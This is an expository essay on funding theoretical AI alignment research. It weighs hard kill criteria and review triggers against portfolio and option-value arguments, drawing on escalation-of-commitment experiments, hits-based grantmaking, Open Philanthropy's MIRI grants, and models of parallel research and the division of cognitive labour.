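# Portfolio and option-value arguments against hard kill criteria for speculative alignment research

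## What a kill criterion is, and why theoretical alignment research resists one

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Developers train modern systems on examples rather than writing out their behaviour by hand, and they can watch what a system does without knowing what it is, in effect, trying to do. Much alignment research is experimental. Researchers train a model, change something and measure the difference. A smaller part, called theoretical or speculative alignment research, is conceptual or mathematical, with few experiments that could show early whether the work is on track.

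Theoretical alignment research is divided into programmes, in each of which one person or team works out a central idea of their own over a long period. Agent foundations, long associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, is the search for mathematical accounts of what it means for something to have beliefs and goals and to reason about itself. The natural abstractions programme, chiefly the work of John Wentworth, is based on the conjecture that very different minds studying the same world will settle on mostly the same high-level concepts. If they do, people could hope to find human concepts inside an AI. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, works on formal explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does, with the eventual aim of training models to be helpful and honest.

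Programmes like these cost money every year and can go many years without a result that an outsider would recognise. So a funder has to decide when to stop funding them, and some funders and researchers think the funder should make that decision before the work begins.

### Kill criteria and review triggers

Annie Duke, a former professional poker player whose book *Quit* (2022) is about why people abandon things at the wrong time, has a simple template for a kill criterion. Wharton Global Youth Program's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit* reports it as "If by (date), I have/haven't (reached a particular state), I'll quit." When she plays poker, she leaves the table once she has lost $2,000, whatever the hour. That works for losses that arrive in lumps, but the better criteria combine a state with a date, according to Coaching for Leaders' notes on her advice. Research needs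 the date because a theory programme spends at a steady rate while everyone waits for a success, and without a deadline no one can ever say that the success has definitely failed to arrive.

A hard kill criterion is a condition and a date, fixed in advance, at which funding ends automatically if the programme has not met the condition. A review trigger is also a condition fixed in advance, but it only forces a fresh decision. Duke's list of techniques in the San Diego Union-Tribune's *Do you know when to quit?* also separates the two, with kill criteria as one item and "set intervals" for redoing the cost-benefit analysis as another.

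A team might want a mathematical test for whether a trained neural network is pursuing a goal. Under a hard kill criterion, its grant might end on 30 June 2029 unless the team has proved by then that the test gives the right answer for every network with a single hidden layer. A review trigger could use the same theorem and date, but if the team missed the deadline, the funder would have to call in two outside mathematicians the next day, hear why there was no proof, and decide again whether to pay.

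### The case for deciding in advance

People seem to be worse at judging a failing project when they started it themselves. The classic evidence is Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), an experiment in which 240 business students played a financial executive at a company with falling income. Some students chose which of two product lines would get an extra $10 million, and the rest were told that someone else had chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had either recovered or kept losing money, and divided another $20 million between the two lines. Students gave far more to a failing line when they had picked it themselves than when they had inherited it, even though who made the first choice has no bearing on where the new money would do the most good. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a losing course of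 action because they are responsible for it.

Staw's escalation effect probably exists in some settings, but it is much less reliable than its reputation suggests. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, gave his scenario in Polish translation to a sample about 50% larger than his (365 people after exclusions) and did not find the effect. Personal responsibility had no significant effect on allocations (p = 0.83), and neither did the combination of responsibility and bad news (p = 0.70), where escalation should appear. Participants gave more to whichever line was doing better. The replication left out one step, in which Staw asked the students who made the first choice to justify it in writing. If a need to justify oneself drives escalation, that omission may have mattered. But Singer and Singer (1986) had already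 run Staw's critical condition and seen no escalation, and the preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports only "partial support".

In four experiments, *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) found that people responsible for a failing investment put more money into it, partly because of how they judged the evidence. They sought out information for and against the investment much as other people did, but rated the information in favour of reinvesting more generously. The paper describes the typical escalation situation as one where results fall below expectations, but not so far below that withdrawal is the obvious answer. This closely describes a theory programme in its fourth year. A grant officer who championed the programme could sincerely read every critical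 review of it and still favour renewal.

A commitment made in advance should help, because the officer makes the judgement before having anything to defend, but whether it does depends on who writes it. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested five remedies in experiments with senior executives, who showed a strong tendency to stick with failing product launches. Better information did little, and so did having the executives commit at launch to stopping rules they had written themselves. The two most effective remedies were committing the executives to a rule already set for them and bringing in a new person to make the decision, which worked marginally better. No remedy removed the bias entirely.

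These experiments complicate both the case for hard kill criteria and the case against them. Criteria that a programme and its champion write for themselves appear to be the weak kind, yet much of the advice about kill criteria is meant for people writing their own. A review trigger can apparently do as well as an imposed threshold if someone new makes the decision, but the experiments offer little support for a trigger that returns the decision to the original grant officer. It is also unclear how well product launches stand in for theoretical research, because a launch generates sales figures, and an outsider can write a sensible rule about sales.

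Part of the case for hard criteria doesn't depend on psychology. The money and the researchers could go to other projects, and researchers are scarcer than money. In a small field, the available reviewers often know and like the team, and a request for one more year always seems modest. A known end date may also change what the team does first. Duke uses an example from Astro Teller, who runs Alphabet's research laboratory X: a team trying to put a trained monkey on a pedestal should build the pedestal last, because anyone can build one and doing so doesn't show whether the monkey can be trained. People who can't train the monkey tend to build pedestals instead of giving up, which the notes in Coaching for Leaders' *How to Quit Bad Stuff Faster, with Annie Duke* call "false progress". A team that knows it has three years and will be judged only on the hardest problem has a reason to start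 with that problem.

### Why theory is a hard case

All of this assumes that somebody can name a state worth checking for. In theoretical alignment work that is the difficult part.

ARC used to concentrate on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In one example, a bank trains a model to predict its security-camera footage, hoping to prevent robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict footage in which everything looks fine, even though its internal picture of the bank includes the burglar. The problem is to get the model to report that information. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, says that the problem made philosophical sense but describes trouble translating it into experiments on current models. After three years on such a problem, a researcher may have no more to show than after six months, which is a better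 understanding of why the obvious ideas fail.

In the meantime, a funder mostly gets researchers' own accounts of their progress. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a cycle in which progress on technical problems brought "philosophical clarity", which brought more technical progress. In another post from the center, a researcher who first interned there in 2022 calls 2025 the fastest period of conceptual and theoretical progress since then. Both reports may be accurate, but a team in a dead end could write the same things in good faith, so they do not help a funder much in telling such a team from one that is making progress.

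Success can also be hard to recognise, because a theoretical result is usually several steps away from making an AI system safer. ARC now organises its work around what it calls the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate how often a network produces some output is to sample, which means running the network on many inputs and counting. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of alignment research agendas, gives ARC's current goal as methods that predict such properties by reasoning about the network, with a certificate that the predictions are at least as accurate as sampling. This goal is definite enough for a funder to set a deadline. But to improve safety, the methods must work for the properties that matter to safety, and somebody must then build a training method on top of them. A team could reach the goal in 2028, and nobody might know until well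 into the 2030s whether the result was useful.

Theorists can sometimes produce intermediate signals. The Alignment Research Center has joined with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to run a contest in which entrants try to improve on its estimation algorithms. Whether scores rise is one measure of progress. But because the contest uses small, simple networks with random weights, a rising score is good evidence that the estimation methods are improving and much weaker evidence that they will one day explain a large trained model.

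So a funder who insists on a hard criterion will tend to base it on a proxy such as papers, theorems or a benchmark score, and a programme can satisfy a proxy without making progress. Suppose the imaginary team with its theorem due in June 2029 realises by January that the proof is not coming. It narrows its definition of "goal" until the theorem becomes easy, proves it in March and keeps the grant, but is no closer to a test that anyone could apply to a real system. This can happen without any cheating, because good mathematicians simplify a problem when they are stuck, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a simplification will lead back to the hard problem or away from it.

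Wentworth thinks that something like this has already happened to the whole field. His essay *The Field of AI Alignment* opens with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight, because the light is better there. He claims that most alignment researchers are doing the same, mainly because of selection. In his example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on ELK, comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she can't make progress on it and leaves for policy work (or her funders notice the lack of output and stop paying). Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. He soon has some toy results and feels that he is making progress, and his funders renew his grant. After this has happened with a few hundred people, the field is full of people like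 Bob, whether or not the problems they work on matter.

A threshold set on visible output would speed this up, because it would end Alice's grant on schedule and never end Bob's. But the story is a weaker argument against stopping than it may seem. By Wentworth's account Alice was right to stop, so her funders made no mistake about her. The mistake was renewing Bob's grant, and a criterion based on the hard problem rather than on output would have caught it. Wentworth also believes that some people, physicists above all, do make progress on the hard problems and can see ways to start where others see none. If so, a judge with the right background could perhaps tell whether someone is making progress, even where a count of papers could not.

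*The Field of AI Alignment* assumes that the field mostly works on the wrong things. Wentworth runs a theoretical programme himself, so he is hardly neutral on that point, and he grants that under his model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The selection mechanism does not depend on that assumption, only on output being easier to measure than value, which few people on either side would deny.

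### Two ways of being wrong

A funder deciding whether to continue a programme can mistakenly abandon a promising project or persist with a failing one. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, who study the same choice among innovation managers, call the first an omission error and the second a commission error. For research funding, plainer names are false stop and false continuation.

| | The programme would have succeeded | The programme never will |
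|---|---|---|
| **Funder stops** | False stop: the result is lost or comes later, and usually nobody finds out | Correct stop |
| **Funder continues** | Correct continuation | False continuation: money and researchers' years go to nothing, in plain view |

The dispute over hard kill criteria is at bottom a dispute about how much these two errors cost relative to each other. Say that continuing a programme to its next decision point would waste an amount *C* if the programme is hopeless, and that stopping it would forfeit an amount *L* if it would have succeeded, where *L* is the value of the success after paying for the work. With a probability *p* of success, continuing gains *pL* on average and loses (1 − *p*)*C*. Stopping is the better choice when

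$$p < \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

If *C* is $1 million and *L* is $4 million, the funder should stop once the chance of success drops below 20%. If *L* is $99 million, the funder should continue until the chance drops below 1%. Two people who both put a programme's chance of success at 5% can therefore disagree about whether to end it. In alignment, estimates of *L* differ by far more than in this example, since some people think a working theory could help avert a catastrophe and others doubt that theory will affect the outcome at all.

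Opponents of hard kill criteria rely mainly on two arguments. The portfolio argument is that a funder should judge bets by what the whole set is likely to produce, because a single success could make up for all the failures. This is the reasoning behind hits-based grantmaking. The option-value argument is that a choice is worth more while it stays open, so a funder who stops now gives up whatever further work might have revealed. Critics answer that neither argument sets a date for stopping, and that supporters of a programme with no prospects could cite both every year.

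## Selecting speculative projects by hits-based grantmaking

Hits-based grantmaking means funding projects that will mostly fail, expecting a few large successes to supply most of the value. Holden Karnofsky argued for it in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, the large American funder he then ran. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, and now publishes a revised version of his principles. A theoretical alignment programme is nearly always unlikely to succeed and has little evidence behind it, but Karnofsky argued that neither is a good reason to reject a project.

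### Why a grant that will probably fail can be right

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* explains the arithmetic with two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The second has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. On average the second grant prevents

$$0.9\times 0 + 0.1\times 5{,}000 = 500$$

deaths, so a funder who cares only about expected value should think the two equally good. If success would prevent 6,000 deaths, the risky grant is the better one, even though it will still probably achieve nothing.

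A risky grant can be right, but Karnofsky relied on two further claims to conclude that funders should look for such grants. The first is that outcomes are heavily skewed, so a few enormous successes make up for many failures. The second is that another funder usually adds little to an idea with strong evidence, because that evidence tends to come from a long effort that others have already funded well. Ideas that most experts already like have a similar problem. A funder who demands evidence or consensus therefore filters out many of the projects where its money would matter most. Karnofsky tested any rule of grantmaking by asking whether it would have discouraged the biggest successes imaginable, and he was willing to drop sensible rules that failed this test.

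Under Karnofsky's approach, Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence, a high chance of success or expert agreement. Staff would not have to justify a grant fully in writing, because Karnofsky feared that this requirement would make them avoid grants whose case was hard to write up. The funder also would not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. Karnofsky shared a house with friends who had similar interests, and he thought the good ideas lost by barring such people from advising him would outweigh the reduction in bias. In his ideal grant, a trusted staff member with deep knowledge of a field backs an unusual person with few or no strings attached.

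In alignment theory, where the few qualified reviewers often know the team, dropping these rules removes most of the ways an outsider could catch a mistake. Karnofsky accepted that his grants would often look overconfident and underinformed, and that some might be. In return, he wanted staff to study their fields deeply, seek out the best counter-arguments and tell whoever made the decision about their connections.

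The arithmetic also depends heavily on the chance of success, which nobody can measure. If the true chance is 5%, the risky grant prevents 250 deaths on average, half as many as the safe one, and it seems unlikely that anyone can reliably tell a 5% research idea from a 10% one. Coefficient Giving now says it suspects that its models and intuitions err towards optimism more often than pessimism, and it treats that as a practical reason to prefer lower-risk projects even when a riskier one looks better on paper.

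### What the current principles add

The revised principles still allow grants without strong evidence or consensus. But Coefficient Giving now says it demands a clear strategy and tries to fund only grantees with "clear goals and legible outputs". If its staff aren't sure what success would look like, they don't fund the project. They also forecast a grant's odds of success and track those forecasts. They look for people with strong track records.

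The 2016 essay and the current principles are more compatible than they look, because a team can describe what success would be without evidence that it will succeed. For example, it can write down a theorem without any evidence that it will prove it. But the emphasis has changed. In 2016 the ideal was to trust a well-informed enthusiast, and a grantee could qualify even if outsiders found its aims baffling, which would be harder now.

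The Alignment Research Center's current work would probably pass, because anyone who understands its goal of matching the accuracy of sampling can picture both success and failure. The center's earlier problem, eliciting latent knowledge, is less clear-cut because, although a solution is easy to describe (the model reports the burglar), the work may produce little that a funder can evaluate along the way. A funder could also describe success for the natural abstractions conjecture, though using it to make an AI safer would be a further step.

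Success is hardest to recognise in agent foundations. *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, which tries to summarise the public debate over MIRI's "highly reliable agent designs", notes that it is "not even clear what the disagreement is about" and sets out several cases for the work, each with its own objections. Success might mean that researchers stop being confused about how an idealised agent should reason, or that they produce a precise theory from which engineers could build something. A funder could recognise such a theory, but would have to take the researchers' word for much of their progress in resolving confusion.

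Coefficient Giving's requirement is also ambiguous. Theoretical programmes usually have a clear final goal but no legible outputs on the way to it. Read strictly, the requirement would exclude most such programmes. If a describable final goal is enough, many would pass, but the funder still couldn't tell in year three whether they were getting closer to it.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

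Open Philanthropy faced these difficulties in 2016, when it considered giving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to pay for four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it organised a review of five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four of the five dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The fifth dealt with systems that reason about their own reasoning. Four technical advisers took part, along with seven computer science professors and a graduate student from outside. One programme officer, Daniel Dewey, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

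The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". According to Open Philanthropy, its advisers thought the total output was roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally doubted that solving the research problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the route the field has since followed.

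One paper was an exception. It addressed how software might prove that a new version of itself is safe before installing it, when the new version will need to do the same for its successor. Gödel's theorems rule out the simplest method, because a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency. The paper built a working tool in which each level of a tower of systems can verify the one below. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and recommended support for a follow-up. An internal adviser thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because they expected future AI systems to reason mostly by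 heuristics, not by proving theorems. Another adviser rated it about as promising as other safety proposals. A funder who asked only specialists in theorem proving would have heard that the work was excellent but learned little about whether it mattered for AI.

In a reply titled *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, MIRI's executive director, Soares (2016), agreed that two of the papers were not particularly compelling on their own. He argued that their value lay in how they fitted together, which had led to logical induction, a more general method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. He also accepted that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. He guessed that the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align AI smarter than humans without a principled understanding of its reasoning, a question that a review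 of individual papers could hardly settle.

MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. This may well have been right. If so, the funder learned little from the reviews, and MIRI could not use them to show that it deserved more money.

Open Philanthropy decided against the larger grant and gave $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) described as its largest grant to date. The main argument for the grant was Open Philanthropy's uncertainty about its own assessment. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and if its research was better than it looked, other funders were unlikely to support it. Open Philanthropy also expected the grant to bring more people and more varied approaches into the field. It wanted to recognise MIRI's early role in describing the alignment problem, and to compensate its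 senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Hits-based reasoning supported giving something but did not determine the amount, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that someone could have argued for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year.

The funder thought it would probably renew the grant after a year, but planned a deeper reassessment after two. To renew at that point, it would probably need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research, impressive results from a newer machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit. These conditions were close to a review trigger, although almost anything could have met the last one.

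Open Philanthropy made the increase before the two years were up, committing $3.75 million over three years in October 2017. It gave two main reasons. A machine-learning researcher whom it considered outstanding, and who cared about AI safety, had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had also now made several other grants in the area, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach. It was still sceptical on balance because of its advisers' opinions, but it saw a more robust case that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable.

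This makes sense in hits-based terms, because one excellent judge who sees enormous potential may be better evidence of a possible hit than ten who find a project acceptable. But a funder who keeps consulting experts will eventually find an enthusiast for almost anything, so the first rave review should count for less when many lukewarm ones came before it. Open Philanthropy did at least have particular criteria for the reviewer, and had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited. It is also unclear how far praise for logical induction answered the original doubt, which was about the work's relevance as well as its quality.

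Later grants raised MIRI's yearly support further and came with shorter explanations. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records $2,652,500 over two years, on top of the 2017 grant. The pros and cons were much the same as before, and a committee's combined judgments determined the amount. In 2020 Open Philanthropy used the same procedure to recommend $7,703,750. Together with the remainder of the 2019 grant, that came to $4.38 million a year for two years, or about 60% of the budgets MIRI (2020) predicted for the period. The four general grants add up to about $14.6 million, and yearly support had grown almost ninefold since 2016.

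None of this shows whether the theory was a good bet. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a $10 million donation from Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had been Open Philanthropy's main source of money. But it also says that MIRI's strategy has changed significantly since 2019, so MIRI's more recent funding doesn't show whether the theory was a good bet either.

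### Counting the hits

Karnofsky's evidence for hits-based giving is mostly historical. The Rockefeller Foundation funded agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, often credited with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick funded early research behind the contraceptive pill. But people know about these cases because they worked. The return on hits-based giving is the total benefit divided by the total spending, including spending on ambitious grants that achieved nothing. We can't tell from the famous successes whether one such grant in ten succeeds or one in ten thousand.

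Karnofsky acknowledged possible survivorship bias in a footnote, but argued that the examples did not come from a huge pool, since the donors would probably already have appeared on fairly short lists of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issues. This helps somewhat, but even a few donors can make a great many grants, and there were presumably other issues on which no donor had a hit. Agricultural researchers could also measure their yields at every harvest, so even a fair sample of such projects would be an uncertain guide to theoretical work.

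In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford worried that hits-based giving with poor selection could become "random giving", which would do about as well as the average project in its field. To measure how often such giving succeeds, he offered $1,500, later $2,000, for a study of large foreign-aid funders between 1975 and 2000. The study would compare five funders that took big risks with five that relied on evidence, using 40 grants with the funders' names hidden. In August 2017 he reported that the project was not feasible because most of the biggest foundations had no public digital grant records, and the records that were available typically began after 2000.

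In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) rated 23 grants, worth $803,650 in total, from a fund that supports work on the long-term future, including AI alignment. He rated them at least two years after they were awarded. Eleven, with about 40% of the money, had done as well as expected or better. Six had fallen short, and he found too little information to judge the other six. The success rate by number of grants was therefore between 48% and 74%, depending on how many of those last six succeeded.

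This is far from the 90% failure rate that Karnofsky was prepared to accept. Sempere was instinctively disappointed by the result but allowed that the fund might have been taking the right amount of risk. Someone else could reasonably conclude that it had been too cautious. The ratings also can't test the main claim of hits-based giving, because Sempere compared each grant with its own purpose and did not estimate how much good it did. One of the 23 grants could have produced nearly all the benefit. The grants were also varied, and included videos about AI alignment and a community centre in Moscow. The most useful finding for theoretical research may be that some grantees with no trace online, which Sempere at first took as a sign of failure, had in fact produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A kill criterion based on public output would have counted them as failures.

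Even with perfect records, it would take a long time to identify a funder who chooses grants badly. Suppose a funder claims that each of its grants has an independent 10% chance of a hit. If the claim were true, ten straight failures would still happen 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). It would take 29 straight failures for the probability to fall below 5%. If each theoretical bet takes a decade to resolve, the people who chose the grants may have retired before the results are known.

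### When a failed bet does harm

Someone who buys shares in a start-up can lose no more than the price of the shares, but a philanthropic grant can do harm beyond the money spent. The example of the two grants leaves this out by assuming that failure achieves nothing. If the risky grant also had a 5% chance of causing 5,000 deaths, its expected benefit would fall from 500 lives to 250. At a 10% chance, it would fall to zero.

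Alignment theory could do harm in several ways. An insight into how agents reason might help someone build more capable AI before anyone can make it safe, and a flawed safety argument might give developers confidence they shouldn't have. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had already done some harm, because its undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of association with MIRI. Open Philanthropy made the grant even though it thought more harm of this kind was possible.

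Defenders of hits-based giving reply that they already take harm into account. Karnofsky recommended considering the worst plausible case as well as the best, and using it to decide how cautiously to proceed and how hard to search for counter-arguments. Coefficient Giving aims for projects whose worst case is acceptable. This is a fair answer where people can foresee the harm, but it works less well for a theory whose best case nobody can describe in detail, because the worst case will be just as vague. The risk may also grow as the work succeeds, since a theory that explains nothing is unlikely to help anyone build a dangerous system.

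Possible harm also raises the chance of success below which a funder should stop. If a hopeless programme would waste $1 million and a successful one would gain $99 million, that threshold is 1%. If continuing the hopeless programme would also do expected harm worth $4 million, the threshold rises to 5/104, or just under 5%.

### Looking again after the grant

Hits-based reasoning applies to the decision to make a grant. A 90% chance of failure need not rule a project out, but a funder who accepts those odds at the start can still review the project later and stop funding it. Karnofsky hoped for a world in which people pursue ideas that excite them and the better ideas gain support "as more work is done and value is demonstrated", which requires somebody to check whether the work has shown value. With its 2016 grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy both funded research it doubted and said in advance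 what it would want to see before funding MIRI again.

The same calculation that justified a first grant can count against a second. Suppose a funder chooses a risky $1 million project with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths over a safe one that would prevent 500 for the same money. After three years, the most promising approaches have failed. The funder now puts the chance of success at 2%, and the team asks for another $1 million. That grant would prevent 100 deaths on average, so the funder should switch to the safe project, even if the first grant was a reasonable bet.

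## Spreading money across many cheap theoretical projects

Under the portfolio argument, a programme whose chance of success has fallen to 2% or 3% may still be worth funding as one of many. A funder who drops it for that reason is judging it alone. People often support the argument by comparing it to investing, where diversification is standard advice, but investors diversify to reduce risk, a reason many philanthropists don't share.

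### Why diversification alone gains nothing

Most investors would mind a large loss more than they would enjoy a gain of the same size. Holding many different shares suits them because it makes a large loss less likely while leaving the average return about the same. A funder who only maximises expected value cares only about the average. In *Combining portfolios of risky research projects within a science of science funding*, Buzzacchi (2022) applied financial portfolio theory to research grants and concluded that a funder who is indifferent to risk should rank projects by expected return and fund them in that order.

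Suppose each of twenty programmes costs $1 million and has a 3% chance of a result worth $100 million. If the values of the results add up, each programme returns $3 million on average and the set returns $60 million. These averages are the same whether the programmes succeed or fail independently or all together. If a new programme offers a 4% chance of such a result at the same price, the funder should replace one of the twenty with it, even if it closely resembles the others.

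Buzzacchi thinks diversification would not necessarily lead cautious funders to take more risks. A cautious funder who allows for diversification favours projects that add little to the risk of the whole set. In one of his examples, this makes the riskiest project, which also has the highest expected return, less likely to win funding. Anyone who wants funders to back strange theories should therefore be wary of the financial version of the argument.

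He also points out that research results are public goods, so it makes no difference to society whether one agency funds two complementary projects or two agencies fund one each. A funder should therefore consider what others are already funding. A funder that supports only agent foundations research may be adding variety to the field, while five funders with varied portfolios may all have chosen much the same projects.

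If spreading money has a value beyond reducing risk, it has to come from the way research works.

### When one success is enough

A second solution to a problem is usually worth much less than the first. In the 1950s John Nash and Ennio De Giorgi solved the same open problem about differential equations, using different methods and without knowing of each other's work. Buzzacchi uses this case to argue for funding both approaches, since that would have reduced the risk of finding no solution. But once one of them had succeeded, the other's success added little.

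If *n* programmes each have a chance *p* of success, and are independent of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If twenty independent programmes each have a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6. The chance of at least one is lower than 60% because sometimes two or more programmes succeed, and the extra successes count only towards the expected number.

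When only the first success counts, each new bet is worth less than the one before. A funder who already has *n* bets gains

$$p(1-p)^nV$$

from adding another, where *V* is the value of a solution. If a solution is worth $100 million, the first bet is worth $3 million and the twentieth about $1.7 million. At a cost of $1 million each, the funder should stop at 37 bets, because the thirty-eighth would be worth slightly less than it cost. So even a good case for many bets has a limit, and the limit depends on the value of success.

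One success may also not be enough in alignment. A test for whether a network is pursuing a goal may be useless until someone else works out how to train networks that pass it. If solving alignment takes two successes, the chance of getting them from the twenty programmes is only 12%.

### Paying for several approaches at once

The classic economic case for parallel bets comes from Richard Nelson, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells and extends an example from Nelson's 1961 paper. In the example, the Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft and doesn't know which design will work best. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design then has a 40% chance of turning out to be good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months.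 Otherwise, finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months.

With a single prototype, the expected cost is

$$10 + 0.4\times 50 + 0.6\times 100 = 90$$

million dollars. A second prototype adds $10 million but raises the chance of at least one good design from 40% to 64%. That saves $12 million on average in the later stage, so paying for two prototypes is both cheaper and faster than paying for one.

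| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

If each month of delay costs the Air Force another $1 million, building three prototypes at once is the best of Nelson's parallel options. Scherer objected that Nelson had compared parallel strategies only with a single attempt, so he added the sequential strategy in the last row of the table. A funder who tries one design at a time, moving on if it looks poor, will spend less than with any of the parallel strategies but wait longer. The better choice depends on how much is lost during the wait. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years therefore has a stronger reason to fund theories side by side than someone who expects it in 2070,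 provided the theories could be finished in time.

Combining the two strategies also works well. In one of Scherer's calculations, each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance of at least one success over six periods. The cheapest plan starts with 6 attempts in the first period and, as long as they all fail, gradually raises the number per period to 17. In another calculation, with a 1% chance per attempt, spreading the attempts over two periods was substantially more profitable than making them all at once, but adding a third or fourth period increased profit only a little.

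In an earlier RAND memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects most clearly when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Alignment theory appears to meet all three conditions. But the aircraft example also assumes that 20 months of work reveals which designs are good, which isn't true of alignment theory. If the prototypes revealed nothing, a second one would cost another $10 million without helping anyone choose between designs.

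Nelson's model also gives little support for keeping every project going. The Air Force pays for three prototypes so that it can drop two on a known date. The atomic bomb project worked in a similar way. According to Scherer, American officials initially supported five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and carried four into production. Centrifuges were among the two most promising methods in December 1941, but they proved intractable, and officials cancelled the production plant in November 1942. That was probably the right decision, even though the idea was sound. Centrifuges later became the preferred method for poorer countries, but they could hardly have been ready for a wartime deadline.

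### Dividing researchers between methods

Spreading money can also help because a programme's first researchers usually add more than its later ones. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can either use X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method gives any individual chemist the better chance, so every chemist chooses it, and in Kitcher's story they still haven't found the structure.

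Kitcher then asks how someone in charge of all *N* chemists would divide them. In his first version, a method with *n* workers succeeds with probability

$$p_i(1-e^{-kn}).$$

Here *pᵢ* is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited labour, and *k* measures how quickly extra workers bring it towards that limit. For simplicity Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. The chance of finding the structure is then highest when the number of workers on the first method is

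$$n=\frac{kN+\ln p_1-\ln p_2}{2k}.$$

Suppose there are 20 alignment theorists and two approaches, whose chances of success are limited to 10% and 5% however many people work on them. If *k* is 0.2, the first person to join an approach achieves about 18% of what unlimited labour could. The formula puts about 12 people on the better approach and 8 on the worse one, because a thirteenth person on the better approach would add very little. Together they have a 13.1% chance of success, compared with 9.8% if all 20 choose the better approach. But if *k* is 0.02, so that each extra person makes only a little progress, all 20 should work on the better approach. Kitcher's second version, in which a method needs a critical mass of workers before it makes much progress, can also favour putting everyone on one approach.

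Kitcher defends keeping a small minority of scientists on an unpopular theory, and his historical examples show why this is uncomfortable for the people involved. Joseph Priestley was wrong about the phlogiston theory of burning and defended it for longer than was probably reasonable, while Alexander du Toit turned out to be right about continental drift, which he defended when physicists seemed to have shown that it was impossible. A funder at the time could not have known which of them was right, and Kitcher thinks science was better off for having both.

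A minority approach has to be able to lose eventually, though. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) models scientists who choose between methods, learn from the results and share them. If everyone follows the method that currently looks best, a run of misleading results can turn the whole group away from the better one, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Something like this happened in research on stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study persuaded researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and they did not find out otherwise until the 1980s. In Zollman's model, variety lasts longer if scientists see fewer of each other's results or start with extreme beliefs. If both are true, it lasts indefinitely and the scientists never agree on the truth.

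Theoretical alignment may well have both features, since its results are hard for outsiders to interpret and founders of programmes tend to have strong convictions. If so, the field may already protect variety more than is useful, and a funder who promises never to stop funding a programme would make this worse.

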